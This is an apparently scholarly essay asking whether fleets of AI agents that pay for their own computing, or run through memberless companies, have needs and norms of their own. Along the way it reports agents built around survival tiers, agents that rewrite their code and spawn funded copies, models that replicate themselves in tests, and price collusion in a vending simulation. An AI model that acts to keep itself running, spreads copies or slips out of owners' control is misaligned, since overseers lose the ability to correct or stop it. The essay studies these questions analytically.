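The earlier tests are easier to apply because they depend on what ends a system and how it responds. Suppose a bakery has six staff and £60,000 in the bank. It spends £30,000 a month, and its sales fall to £25,000 a month after a new competitor opens. It is now losing £5,000 a month and will run out of money in a year.

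*Insolvency as a viability boundary.* A company is insolvent when it cannot pay its debts as they fall due. This boundary comes partly from what the company needs in order to keep operating. If the bakery could not pay, the miller would stop delivering flour and the bakers would eventually stop turning up, even if insolvency law were abolished. The boundary also resembles Tierra's reaper, a written rule for removing programs, because courts and creditors decide what happens to an insolvent company.

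An insolvent bakery may stay open, though, if its creditors wait for their money or a buyer keeps it running. A bakery can also close while it is solvent because its owner wants to retire.

*Budgeting as regulation.* The £60,000 is a buffer, like a seal's blubber. A monthly forecast lets the manager respond to how quickly the money is running out. With a year's money left, the manager might try new products, but if the bakery had only £10,000, enough for two months, the manager might drop the late shift at once. A company that acts on its forecasts in this way passes the test for adaptivity.

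*Replacement of staff as turnover.* If the bakery replaces its longest-serving employee each year, none of its six original staff remain after six years. It may still have the same recipes, lease and debts. Unlike an ant colony, which raises its own ants, the bakery hires people whom others have raised, but it does produce their jobs. The bookkeeper would survive without the bakery, but the post of bookkeeper exists only while the bakery pays for it, and the bakery needs someone to keep track of its money. So the post meets the criterion of mutual dependence better than the person does.

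### How many businesses survive

The UK's Office for National Statistics reported in November 2025 that 38.4% of businesses born in 2019 had survived for five years, which is equivalent to losing about 17% of the remaining businesses each year. The yearly death rate among all active businesses was lower, ranging from 9.8% to 11.9% between 2019 and 2024. ABC Money's *UK business births rise to 326,000 as deaths fall to 271,000* (2026) reports that the death rate fell to 9.4% in 2025, and that five-year survival among businesses born in 2020 ranged from 34.6% in the West Midlands to 43.8% in Northern Ireland.

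These figures show that businesses often close, especially young ones, but not how many ran out of money. The ONS counts a business as dead when it stops trading and comes off the tax registers, which also happens when a solvent owner gives up. The figures also don't show how well businesses regulate themselves. Young businesses may close more often because they have small reserves, their managers are inexperienced, or many were bad ideas.

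Most of these businesses are hardly groups either. According to ONS figures, no more than about 30% of the businesses born in 2024 had two or more employees. The ONS also warns that large numbers of businesses register at a single postcode, which affects the survival rates. A register entry is therefore poor evidence of a separate self-maintaining system.

International guidance advises statisticians to wait two years before calculating business death rates, in case some businesses start up again. The ONS publishes sooner and estimates how many will. A fleet of agents that restarts from its files after two months would therefore not be unusual among businesses. But this is a counting convention, and it doesn't determine whether the restarted fleet is the old one or a new one.

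### Whose need is it?

A bakery's failure can hurt its owners, staff and creditors. If one of these groups always gained when the company continued and lost when it ended, we could say the company's need was really that group's. The table gives three cases in which this does not happen.

| What happens | The company | Who has different interests |
|---|---|---|
| The owners close a solvent bakery and sell its valuable building | Ends | The owners, who gain |
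| A rival hires all the bakers at higher pay | Ends | The staff, who gain |
| An insolvent bakery keeps trading and runs up more debt | Continues for a while | The creditors, who lose |

What the bakery needs to continue is therefore separate from what any of these people want. But that alone doesn't give it a norm of its own. Damp can ruin a wall that its owner wants to demolish, and we don't conclude that the wall has interests. The bakery differs from the wall because it has to keep acting to exist. It sells bread to pay for the work and flour that go into the next day's bread.

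Maturana went further and argued that a human society tends over time to preserve its own stability as a unit rather than the well-being of its members. He thought this pushed societies towards totalitarianism unless people deliberately chose otherwise. If he was right, a group can have standards that conflict with those of its members. But he presented this as a consequence of his theory and gave no measurements.

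A better objection is that people do all of the bakery's regulating. The manager who drops the late shift may be protecting their own salary. Even a manager who puts the company first has a metabolism, so someone who takes the strict position on metabolism can trace every norm in the bakery back to living bodies. Firms are good evidence that a group can regulate itself around its revenue, but much weaker evidence that a group with no living members could have norms of its own.

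### The soft budget constraint

The Hungarian economist János Kornai (1986) explains in *The Soft Budget Constraint* that the link between a firm's spending and its earnings loosens when an outside institution, typically the state, covers the excess spending through subsidies, tax exemptions or easy credit. The more probable a rescue seems, the "softer" the budget constraint. The firm then responds less to prices and becomes less efficient. In *The Place of the Soft Budget Constraint Syndrome in Economic Theory*, Kornai (1998) calls this a theory of exit, meaning a theory of how organisations come to an end.

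Version A has an extremely soft constraint, because the operator always tops up the treasury. Version B has a hard one, provided nobody expects a rescue. Suppose version B is losing money and will stop unless it cuts its numbers or somebody rescues it. Cutting would cost it $3,000 in lost customers, while stopping would cost it $20,000 in future surplus. If p is the probability of a rescue, a program that minimises expected losses should cut when

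(1 − p) × $20,000 > $3,000

If p, the probability of a rescue, is zero, the program cuts because the expected loss from not cutting is $20,000. At a p of 0.9, the expected loss falls to $2,000 and the program does nothing. It stops cutting once p reaches 0.85, so the prospect of a rescue can stop the program from regulating itself even if the rescue is not certain.

Kornai's point about prices suggests another test. If the price of computing rises from $10 to $12 per agent a day, the fleet's costs rise to $480 a day, while its income stays at $440. In version A the operator pays the extra $40, and the fleet can carry on. In version B the treasury can cover the shortfall for 300 days. Closing agents would not be enough, because each agent now costs $12 and earns $11. The fleet would have to use less computing for each job or charge its customers more. If it did neither, it would behave like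 a firm with a soft budget constraint even though its real constraint was hard.

The judge therefore has to distinguish what will happen to the fleet from what its agents have been led to expect. If the operator of version B falsely promises to cover all losses, the agents may let the treasury run out. If the operator of version A threatens never to pay again but always does, the agents may budget carefully even though the fleet would continue without it. Careful budgeting is evidence of self-regulation, but to tell whether the fleet could fail, the judge has to know whether the operator would actually cover its losses.

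Rescue can also make a firm dependent on its rescuer's favour. Kornai notes that the soft budget constraint usually goes together with rent seeking, which means seeking income through favours instead of production. A state-supported firm that neglects its customers but works hard to please a minister may be protecting the support that keeps it going. Version A's fleet would depend on its operator's goodwill in the same way if the operator could lose patience.

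### Members that need nothing

The most important difference between the example fleet and a firm is that the fleet's agents may have no needs, while the people in a firm need food, sleep and shelter whether or not the firm survives. Radosavljevic concludes that a firm's self-production is tied to the bodily self-production of its employees, and Tomczyk similarly attributes a human group's norms to its living members.

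Every bakery that has struggled to stay open contained people with something to lose, so perhaps those people supplied all the norms. This clearly weakens the argument from firms to fleets of AI agents. On Maturana's definition, a group of agents that are not alive cannot be a social system. In practice, the staff of a struggling bakery have reasons to save it that nobody had to give them, such as rent to pay. If the agents need nothing, the fleet may do nothing when its funds run low unless training, instructions or selection has made it respond.

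A system can have norms of its own even if its parts have no needs, as a bacterium does although its molecules need nothing. Whitaker reports that Maturana and Varela later distinguished organisms from human societies by how much autonomy their components have, which is very little in an organism and a great deal in a society. If agents have no needs, the fleet is closer to an organism in this respect. It could shut down ten agents without harming them, whereas a bakery that dismisses a baker harms someone who has needs. The analogy is incomplete because the fleet, unlike an organism, does not make its own components.

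The members' lack of needs would also make it easier to tell whether a norm belongs to the group. When a bakery cuts its costs, we can rarely tell whether the staff are protecting the company or their own jobs, because both motives usually lead to the same conduct. Agents that need nothing have no jobs to protect. If version B shrinks to 30 agents in time to save its treasury, it keeps the fleet from ending, and the ten agents that close lose nothing.

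The agents may also be cutting the fleet's numbers because they were instructed to, or because they are imitating what people write about struggling companies. The judge could delete any instruction about the treasury, describe the fleet's finances in neutral words, and see whether the fleet still cuts its numbers as the money runs low. If it does, an instruction doesn't explain the cut and imitation is less likely, though the fleet may still have learned from people how to look after itself.

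## Checking who owns the collective

Once a bakery has paid its bills, its owners are entitled to whatever is left. If somebody owns a collective of AI agents in the same way, one might argue that its norms must be the owner's:

1. Everything the collective gains goes to its owner.
2. So the collective does well only insofar as its owner gains.
3. So the standard by which it does well or badly is the owner's.

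If this *argument from ownership* is sound, a collective can have its own norms only if nobody owns it. Since 2011, programmers, artists and lawyers have tried to design *self-owning artifacts*, machines or programs that hold their own money or title so that no person is entitled to the proceeds.

### A file store and a taxi

The idea came from the digital currency Bitcoin. Banks open accounts only for people and organisations, but anything that holds the secret key to a bitcoin wallet can spend the money in it. A program can hold a key. *Can an augmented forest own and utilise itself?* (Seidler, Kolling and Hampshire, 2016) quotes a forum post from July 2011 in which a user called julz suggested that a program could sell services and rent its own computing. julz thought the obvious plan was for the program to send its programmer any profit beyond what it needed to keep running. Even under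 this plan, the program's costs come out first, and the programmer gains only what is left.

Maxwell (2011), in *StorJ*, worked out an example, a program that stores files for a fee and pays for its servers out of its revenue. It would not be intelligent enough to find new hosting companies, so it would buy that knowledge from people whenever it was ready to copy itself:

1. The program asks for offers. Each bidder supplies a script for setting up a copy with a new hosting company, and puts up more than the full cost of starting it.
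2. The parent program tests the new copy, sends it customers and takes a share of its profits.
3. If the copy doesn't pay or customers complain, the parent closes it and keeps the money.
4. If the copy does well, the parent repays the bidder with interest and gives the copy control of itself.

The Bitcoin Wiki's *Agent* adds that a copy has to at least break even, because the hosting company will delete it when its balance runs out.

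Mike Hearn, a Bitcoin developer who had worked at Google, applied the idea to driverless taxis. In the BBC's *Could driverless cars own themselves?*, he describes a taxi that competes for passengers and pays for its own fuel, insurance and repairs. It also hires programmers to improve its software, and tries each update on half its pick-ups before deciding whether to keep it. Taxis with money to spare pool it to order new ones from a factory, and each new taxi pays those taxis part of its profits until it has paid off this "birth loan". When there is too little work, a taxi can switch itself off for a while or drive to another city. If it still can't afford fuel, it goes bankrupt and is salvaged.

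Hearn wanted to program the taxis to keep their profits slim. That norm would come from him, even though he would own none of the taxis. The need for fuel would not come from him, because a taxi programmed to charge as much as possible would need fuel too.

Neither design went beyond a proposal. Hearn called his taxi a thought experiment and was not working on it. David Bailey, an expert on the car industry, doubted that it could compete with large fleets, which would be cheaper to build and supply.

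### Corporations without managers

A program with its own money still runs on somebody's machine. The machine's owner could switch the program off, or rewrite it to send him all its money. In *Bootstrapping A Decentralized Autonomous Corporation* (2013), Vitalik Buterin, who later co-founded the Ethereum network, saw this as the first challenge for his proposal to replace a company's managers with code. He wanted to turn the company's mission statement into a program that would earn revenue, pay people and find its own hardware.

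His solution was to run the program on many machines, none of which would hold the whole key to the company's wallet. It relies on *secret sharing*, a way of dividing a number into N shares so that any K of them reveal it but K − 1 do not. If K is 2, the secret can be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. For example, the secret in this line is 7:

y = 7 + 3x

Three machines each hold one point on the line: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret, but one point is not enough to find the secret because countless lines pass through that point.

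In Buterin's example, any 501 of 1,000 machines can together sign payments without any of them seeing the whole key. The computation grows with the cube of the number of machines, so 1,000 machines need about a million times as many steps as 10. No single machine's owner could take the money, but the owners of 501 machines could do so together.

Buterin expected that a company without managers would still need people to do the physical work, and such a company can also have owners. The P2P Foundation's *Decentralized Autonomous Corporations* quotes his description of these corporations as having tradeable shares that may entitle their holders to continuing payments. He contrasts them with a non-profit kind, the *decentralised autonomous organisation* or DAO, in which people make money by taking part, not by investing.

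### A forest and a metal flower

Seidler and his co-authors, members of the Berlin art collective terra0, proposed a forest that would buy itself using a *smart contract*, a program that runs on a blockchain (a record that many computers keep jointly). The founders buy some woodland and sign it over to the contract in return for tokens, which represent a debt to them. Every six months, a program uses satellite pictures to work out how much timber loggers can take without reducing the tree population. The contract sells licences for that amount and uses the income to buy back the tokens. Once it has bought them all, the forest counts as its own sole shareholder and can start buying more land.

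The trees are separate from the contract, though. They have needs, but the contract protects them only by limiting felling. Without that limit, a contract that maximised its income might sell every tree.

The collective has since changed its plan. According to the LAS Art Foundation's *Autonomous Forest*, by November 2025 terra0 had set up two forest plots at Reesdorf, near Berlin, run by a German non-profit association and a DAO. Peaster (2025), in *The New Autonomous Forest Experiment on Ethereum*, explains that the association owns the land, while people who buy and lock up digital tokens can vote on what it does. The project aims to take the forest out of the market instead of having it sell timber. Nearly ten years after the proposal, the forest has not bought itself, and people make the decisions.

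Primavera De Filippi, a legal scholar and artist, has come closer to building what she described. In 2014 she began work on *Plantoids*, metal sculptures of plants that collect donations to pay for their own offspring. By her account in Verbist's *Primavera De Filippi* (2017), a Plantoid that has collected enough money invites artists and programmers to propose a new one. The program cannot judge art, so the donors vote on the proposals, and the votes of those who gave more count for more. The winners receive the money and build the offspring.

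CoinDesk (2015) reported that the first Plantoid had received only $3.38 of the roughly $1,000 it might need. Myers (2015), in *Plantoid*, noted that contracts on Ethereum could not yet manage bitcoin. Donors now receive a digital "seed", and the Plantoid earns royalties whenever someone resells the seed. But De Filippi calls autonomy "an aspiration" in an interview with Meier, *When the Artwork Hires the Artist*, and says she still often makes the new Plantoids herself and constantly repairs the systems around them.

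According to STWST's *plantoid*, nobody can own a Plantoid as an object, although the law does not recognise it as a person. This describes the makers' intention better than the legal position, because if the sculpture is not a legal person, it cannot own the metal it is made of either.

De Filippi also designed Plantoids so that they could not die. Donations help a Plantoid reproduce, but it does not need them to survive. The last column of the table shows how much the designs differ in this respect.

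| Design | What exists | What happens if it has no income |
|---|---|---|
| File store | An essay | The hosting company deletes it |
| Taxi | A thought experiment | It runs out of fuel and goes for salvage |
| Buterin's corporation | A design | It cannot pay for work or hardware |
| Forest | Two plots that an association owns | The trees keep growing |
| Plantoid | Sculptures that De Filippi maintains | It does not reproduce |

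### A company with no members

A self-owning program has trouble making contracts because most legal systems treat it as a thing. Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, explains that only a person in law can act for someone else or have others act for it. A company is a person in law, however, and Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, proposed using one as a shell for a program. His method uses the limited liability company, or LLC, a common American form of business whose owners are called members:

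1. A founder sets up an LLC and is its only member.
2. The founder writes an operating agreement, the contract that governs the company internally, which binds the company to do whatever a particular program decides.
3. The founder withdraws, and the agreement provides for the company to continue without members.

The program controls the company, which is a legal person, but is not a legal person itself. The company owns what it earns, and no member is entitled to a share. *In the Company of Robots* (Bayern, 2021) argues that this works under existing law and does not depend on the program's intelligence, so a program as simple as a thermostat's would be enough.

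The legal dispute is about the third step. The model statute that many American states have followed dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can override. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, disagrees in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). He argues that the statutes assume that an LLC has members, and that courts would not let a gap in the wording create a kind of company legislators never intended.

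Bayern (2019) answers such doubts by comparing a company that has no members with one whose thousands of members must all agree before it can act. He suggests that nobody controls either company in practice. This is a good argument about control but a weaker one about ownership, because the thousands of members might still be entitled to the profits. Bayern adds that only one jurisdiction has to permit memberless companies, because others generally accept the internal rules of a company formed elsewhere.

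Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, agreed with Bayern about the law and found this alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki warns that companies without human controllers would do best in crime, terrorism and other antisocial activities, where they have the greatest advantage over companies that people control. Part of the advantage is presumably that nobody can send a program to prison. A company would also give the program an identity, which would help it hide that it was a program while it traded and built up wealth. The program wouldn't need norms of its own to be dangerous, since one that ran an extortion business would do just as much harm if it were only following its absent founder's instructions.

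A 2021 Wyoming statute allows a smart contract to manage an LLC that registers as a DAO. But as originally passed, it required the contract to be open to updates, and it dissolved any DAO that took no action for a year. These rules make it harder to start a program and leave it running unattended forever.

Other states have ruled out legal personality for AI itself, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These laws do not obviously block Bayern's method, in which the legal person is the company and not the program. A 2025 Ohio bill, House Bill 469, more directly targets such arrangements because it would also bar AI systems from owning property or managing companies.

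### The cow and the fountain

Utah's law denies legal personality to animals, plants and land as well as AI. A cow in Utah is therefore somebody's property and not a legal person, but it still needs water. Its owner may sell all its milk and keep all the money, which is the first step of the argument from ownership. The second step does not follow, because if milk prices double on a day when the cow has nothing to drink, the owner gains while the cow does badly.

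A defender of the argument can reply that cattle had needs before anyone owned them, whereas an artifact has only the purposes its owner gives it. The copies of Maxwell's file store are a test of this reply. Until a copy has proved itself, its parent takes part of its profits and can close it. After that, the copy controls itself, but it needs money to pay for hosting just as much before this change as after it. So either the need already gave the copy a norm of its own while the parent was in charge, or the need is not enough for a norm and the change adds nothing.

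Arbel (2026) and co-authors separate ownership from goals in companies as well. They propose an "A-corp", which people would own and AI systems would run. The human owner would be someone the law could connect with the AI systems' actions. Arbel and co-authors predict that these systems would share control only with others that had the same goals, so the company would come to have coherent goals of its own. Even if that happened, those goals might not be things the company needs. The prediction does not depend on removing the owner.

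Suppose a spring-fed fountain stands in an abandoned village and nobody has any claim to it. If the spring dries up, the fountain stops, but nothing has gone wrong for the fountain, because it had no needs when the villagers owned it and their departure gave it none. Plantoids are a close real counterpart, because their designer intended them to have no owner and not to depend on income.

Ownership therefore does not determine whether a system has norms of its own, but it may affect how close the system is to its limits and whether anyone will rescue it.

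### Version B without an owner

Suppose the operator of version B owns the example fleet and takes the $40 surplus each day, so the treasury stays at $12,000. The operator then moves the treasury and the agents into a company without members and withdraws. Suppose also that the courts accept this arrangement.

The operator's norm of earning a return on the investment no longer applies, because nobody is entitled to a return. The fleet also keeps its surplus. After 100 days it has $16,000, so if income then falls to $300 a day, the money lasts 160 days instead of 120. But computing still costs $400 a day, so the larger treasury only delays the day the money runs out if income stays below that.

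Removing the owner also removes one reason for a rescue. Suppose income falls to $300 for 30 days just as the treasury runs out. Covering the loss would cost an owner $3,000, which the normal surplus would repay in 75 days. An owner who expected the recovery might well pay, and version B would then work like version A for a month. Without an owner, nobody has that reason to pay, although a loyal customer might still donate, as Plantoids' admirers do.

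The founder's instructions may become harder to change. If the operating agreement binds the agents to sell software, no member remains to amend it. Similarly, a charitable trust can follow its founder's wishes long after the founder has died, and those wishes do not become the trust's own just because nobody is left to revise them.

The founder's norm could conflict with what the fleet needs. Suppose customers stop paying for software but would pay $440 a day for translations. An owner could save the fleet by changing the agents' instructions. Without an owner, agents that keep to the agreement will go on offering software until the treasury is empty.

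Without an owner, the fleet's earnings no longer count as anyone else's profit, so the argument from ownership cannot be used against version B. But removing the owner does not show that the fleet has a norm of its own. If covering its costs is such a norm, it was already one when the operator was taking $40 a day.

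## Testing whether agents that pay for their computing have needs

Version B has to find $400 a day for computing whether or not it has an owner, and the case that it has a norm of its own rests on that bill. But a bill is an odd basis for a need. A coin-operated rocking horse stops when the paid time is up, and nobody thinks it needs coins. If the fleet is different, the difference must lie in how it gets its money or in what happens when the money runs out.

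Real cases now exist, because developers have released agents that hold money and buy their own computing.

### Automaton and its survival tiers

The most explicit design is Conway Research's *Automaton*, open-source software that appeared in February 2026. Its documentation defines an automaton as an agent that runs continuously without a human operator and stops existing if it cannot pay. It works as follows:

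1. The agent generates a wallet on Ethereum and uses it to sign in to Conway Cloud, a service that sells computing to AI agents.
2. It starts from a "genesis prompt", an instruction that its creator writes.
3. It reads its balance and history, decides what to do, uses a tool and observes the result. Then it repeats this step.
4. It pays for servers and language models in stablecoins, digital money designed to hold a steady value. For this it can use x402, a protocol that lets programs pay for online services automatically.

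A scheduled program, the *heartbeat*, checks the balance even while the agent is inactive. The balance puts the agent in one of four survival tiers:

| Tier | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Normal | Uses the most capable models and has a fast heartbeat |
| Low compute | Switches to a cheaper model, slows its heartbeat and drops tasks that can wait |
| Critical | Spends as little as possible and looks for any source of income |
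| Dead | Stops, because its balance is zero |

An automaton can rewrite its own code and change its heartbeat while running, but it cannot change its constitution. The constitution has three laws, and the first forbids harm and takes priority over survival. An agent bound by this law could still need money, just as a person who would rather starve than steal still needs food. A successful automaton can also create a "child" by renting a new machine, putting money in the child's wallet, writing its genesis prompt and letting it run.

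This description of the software comes from its documentation. Christopher (2026), in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, noted soon after the launch that the wallets, the heartbeat and x402 already existed, but that nobody had verified whether Conway Cloud worked at a meaningful scale. Conway Research says that an automaton can survive only through honest work that others choose to pay for, but its documentation lists a command that lets the creator add money. If the creator uses that command whenever the balance is low, the automaton has the same finances as version A.

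One agent's log covers more than 230 hours on Conway Cloud. In *Surviving as an AI Agent* (Tiphis), an agent called Fortune Cat reports a balance of $7.61 and says its main source of income is tips for its articles. But it doesn't report how much it has earned or started with, so it may have been running on money it was given.

### Do such agents earn their keep?

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give the condition that an agent has to meet. Over some period, such as a week, its expected revenue R must at least equal its operating costs:

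E[R] ≥ C_inference + C_tools + C_cloud + C_transactions + C_retries

The last term covers computing wasted on failed attempts. Version B meets the condition with $440 against $400, if the $400 includes everything. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues found limited evidence that real agents could meet it for long. They cite a report of one agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also mention a model that costs about $1 an hour to run, or $168 a week. An agent with those earnings and that running cost would be $32 ahead after a week, but the figures come from different systems, and Qu and colleagues do not give the blogging agent's costs.

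Shops run by agents provide more detailed evidence. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a month in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, with help from the testing company Andon Labs. The shop lost money. The agent did not take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of drinks that cost $15 online, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid.

Later that year, Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025), on "phase two", described newer models, better tools and two additional agents, a manager and a maker of merchandise. Most of the loss-making weeks disappeared. The manager probably contributed little to this, since it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic thinks that requiring the shopkeeper to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price helped more. People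 still approved purchases, stacked the shelves and got the agents out of bad deals. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* were more difficult customers. According to Futurism, the agents there started with $1,000 and ruined the business with purchases that included a PlayStation 5 and a live fish.

Under its published instructions, the first shop paid for physical labour but not for running the model. A profitable shop therefore shows that agents can trade successfully, but not that they can cover the cost of running their models.

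Andon Labs also runs a simulation, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, in which each model runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. A model's score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports a test from August in which three models competed in the same market. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. The balances aren't directly comparable with the human estimate, because competition may have lowered everyone's profits. An unofficial summary, *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, says that the simulation also charges agents for the text they write. But the money is simulated, so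 an agent that ran out of it would not have failed to pay a real supplier.

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the conditions of version B by putting six agents on the open internet with a budget of $600 each. Using the models reduced an agent's budget, and the project treated an empty budget as death. No agent earned enough to keep going before its money ran out. From 9 May 2026, the researchers gave the agents an allowance of $15 a day. On day 85 of the project, a stranger paid $5, equal to eight hours of the allowance, for a book of essays by the agent sami. Masumori and colleagues describe this as the first income an agent earned outside any task they had assigned.

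sami's own account is different. samiopenlife, in *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, reports an income of $50 from a single contract to build a bot, and spending of about $2,370. These figures are self-reported. The spending is exactly 79 times the $30 daily budget that the log mentions, so it may be a multiplication rather than a record of payments. On the researchers' figures, $600 at the start and $15 a day from 9 May, sami would have received about $1,140 by then. Whichever figure is right, $50 is less than a twentieth of it.

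The accounts of income might be consistent if the researchers had assigned the $50 job, though this isn't stated in either. Who the customer was also matters, because payments from people close to the project would be more like an allowance than a sale. In *Day 6* of sami openlife, the agent announces that it has joined Their Inc., a company with which Masumori is also affiliated.

Enterprise DNA's popular account, *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later*, leaves out most of these details and repeats a claim that five of the agents ran out of money and shut down while sami supported itself. According to the researchers, the agents kept running on the allowance, and sami did not support itself either.

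Masumori and colleagues blame both the agents, which were much worse at finding useful problems than at solving problems that people gave them, and their surroundings, because many websites require a phone number or proof that the user is human. sami's log records that platforms banned or suspended two publishing accounts and that a marketplace rejected all of sami's bids.

An agent that fails to earn money may still need it. But this failure means that the agents with the best-documented finances depend on patrons, so none of them is yet a real example of version B.

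### The argument that money works as food does

Some developers treat the comparison with food as a design principle. *Economic Mortality*, a draft specification for trading agents, calls an agent's balance of digital dollars its "metabolic substrate". Masumori and colleagues similarly say that a budget "makes persistence normative". Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. A bacterium uses up sugar by staying alive, and a paying agent uses up money by running.
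2. Both have to replace what they use by acting on their surroundings.
3. Both stop if they fail to replace it.
4. Sugar is good for the bacterium because of these facts, so money is good for the agent for the same reason.

The comparison holds even for an agent at rest, which can spend much of its budget just as animals use much of their energy on staying alive. The OpenLife software at first woke sami every five minutes to look for tasks. In *Week 1* (sami openlife, 2026), the agent reports that this used 85% of its budget. If $600 was to last 30 days, or $20 a day, that left $3 a day for everything else.

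The second step excludes the rocking horse, which does nothing to obtain coins. It also excludes an agent funded entirely by an allowance, unless the agent has to do something to keep receiving it.

### Deleting the rule that says "stop at zero"

A sceptic can point out that designers wrote the rule that stops these agents when their money runs out. Similarly, an engineer could bypass the coin slot on a supermarket rocking horse, and the horse would then run at the supermarket's expense. If deleting one line of code would let an agent run without money, the agent seems to need money no more than the horse needs coins.

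The objection is stronger against some designs than others. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes a blockchain agent whose protocol takes a fixed charge from its account every cycle and blocks the next cycle if the account is below a "survival floor". The paper compares this involuntary expense to metabolism. But the protocol's designers chose the charge and the floor, and could set both to zero.

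| System | What sets the limit | What happens if someone deletes the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rocking horse | A timer and a coin slot | It runs at the supermarket's expense |
| OpenLife agent | A program that tracks its budget | It runs at the researchers' expense |
| Blockchain agent | A charge and a floor in its protocol | It runs if somebody pays the network's fees |
| Automaton | Its balance with Conway Cloud | It stops unless Conway Cloud lets it run for free |

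The last row contains the reply to the sceptic. An automaton can edit its own code, so it might delete all four survival tiers and add an instruction never to stop. It would still need a machine and electricity, and the supplier would still want payment. The bill is a real condition outside the agent, and editing the code doesn't remove it.

Conway Research says of an agent that runs out of computing and dies, "This is not a punishment. It is physics." That is only partly true, because suppliers choose when to cut off a customer. Conway Research also offers both the agent's software and the cloud service, so it could remove the rule and waive the bill. The claim is more convincing for an agent that buys from independent suppliers, as version B may do, because the designer could not cancel those suppliers' bills by changing the agent's code.

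### What the balance keeps going

Another objection is that money never becomes part of the agent. A bacterium builds its body from what it eats, while an agent's money goes to a supplier. This matters to anyone who thinks norms require self-production, but a system can need something that never becomes part of it. A lizard, for example, needs the sun's heat to move quickly but doesn't build its body from it. Money does differ from food in that its usefulness depends on what other people charge, while a gram of sugar contains the same energy at any price.

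The objection also raises the question of what the money sustains. sami loses its working memory at the end of each session and starts the next from files that earlier sessions left. In *The Agent in the Paper Is Not Me* (samiopenlife, August 2026), the agent describes the version of itself that answered a survey as gone, although sami was still running. If each session is a separate system, money cannot keep it going, because it will end anyway. The money buys the next session, so the system that needs it must be the series of sessions, which outlasts each session as a body outlasts its cells.

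The possibility of a restart, which complicated the comparison between a fleet and an organism, also matters in practice for these agents. In *$600 to Live* (sami openlife, 2026), the agent says it will be shut down, "possibly forever", when its $600 runs out. The researchers introduced the allowance instead, so the limit was less strict than sami had described, and a budget of zero did not mean a permanent shutdown.

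### Needing money without watching it

An agent that has to pay for its computing can need money without responding to that need. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five leading agents in four environments. At each step, an agent had to estimate the least and the most it would still need to spend, and give a warning if it was unlikely to finish within its budget. Strong agents were not necessarily good at this. The correlation between general strength and budget awareness was only about 0.35, so one accounts for roughly 12% of the variation in the other. An agent that earns well may therefore be slow to notice that it is running out of money. Lin and colleagues also found that training could improve budget awareness.

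Some groups died out in simulations by the company Emergence AI. Asia Business Daily's *Claude Achieves Full Survival and Zero Crime* reports that all the agents running on GPT-5 Mini disappeared within seven days because they did not do enough to survive, while all those running on Gemini lasted 15 days. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (Angelo, 2026) reports that a society of Grok agents died out within four days. The company had published only representative runs, not the full data, so these results are weak evidence about the models, but they illustrate how a group can have a limit that its members fail to guard against.

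Automaton's tiers respond to the balance, but their thresholds are fixed, like that of a fleet that cuts its numbers at $6,000 regardless of the price of computing. Fortune Cat's stated rule, for example, is to switch to low-compute mode when its credits fall below $1. An automaton can edit its own code, so it could raise the threshold when prices rise. That would be better evidence that the regulation was its own, but the documentation reports no case of it.

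The OpenLife agents saved money, waited and changed their strategies as their budgets fell. But the researchers, not sami, first regulated the costly five-minute heartbeat by slowing it. They later let the agents set the interval themselves.

Masumori and colleagues also changed how they described the agents' situation. The original software told each agent that it had no independent goals and should not pursue self-preservation. In late April, they removed this instruction and described the agent as "artificial life, living in the real world". The agents' unprompted activity then rose steeply. The researchers admit that they cannot separate behaviour that emerged on its own from behaviour that the new description encouraged. The earlier survival experiments had the same problem, since a sentence about playing a game changed how some models behaved.

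### Recruiting new instances

A collective of agents could make its own members, whereas firms hire people whom others have raised. This partly answers the objection that social groups, unlike cells, do not produce their components. An automaton rents a machine for its child, funds the child's wallet and writes its instructions. It does not make the language model the child runs on, so it produces a new member mostly from parts a developer has already made. In controlled tests, some language models have set up working copies of themselves on other machines, but it is less certain how reliably they could do this outside such tests.

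An agent can create another agent without adding a member to a self-sustaining group. Cryptoast's *Bitcoin rend possible la première reproduction d'un agent IA OpenClaw* describes a case from February 2026 in which an agent called Molty21 used a Bitcoin wallet to rent a server and buy access to a model for a second agent, AuTomek. AuTomek then worked in marketing for Alby, the company that provided the wallet, and wrote the post on which the article is based. Its work served the company, and nothing in the article suggests that Molty21 needed it. Fortune Cat similarly reports starting 371 short-lived worker agents, all of which had stopped. It carried on without them, so they were more like temporary staff than parts it needed to keep running.

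How copies hold their money affects which system can fail. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements:

- *Independent wallets.* Each copy keeps what it earns, so one can go bankrupt while another does well. The copies may share an ancestor without forming a group that needs anything.
- *A shared wallet.* All the copies earn for and spend from one fund, as the example fleet does. They run out of money together, so the group has a limit of its own.
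- *Two wallets.* Each copy pays its costs from a private wallet. When that balance passes a threshold, part of the surplus goes to a second wallet that it shares with the developer. The need to cover costs then belongs to each copy.

Qu and colleagues expect the shared and two-wallet arrangements to appear first, because developers can profit from them.

Copying can also reduce the danger to a whole lineage. Qu and colleagues say that a lineage can persist when new copies start faster than others are shut down. Suppose ten copies with independent wallets each have an even chance of failing within a year. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that all ten fail is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. The failure of any one copy therefore threatens the lineage much less than it would if that copy were the only one.

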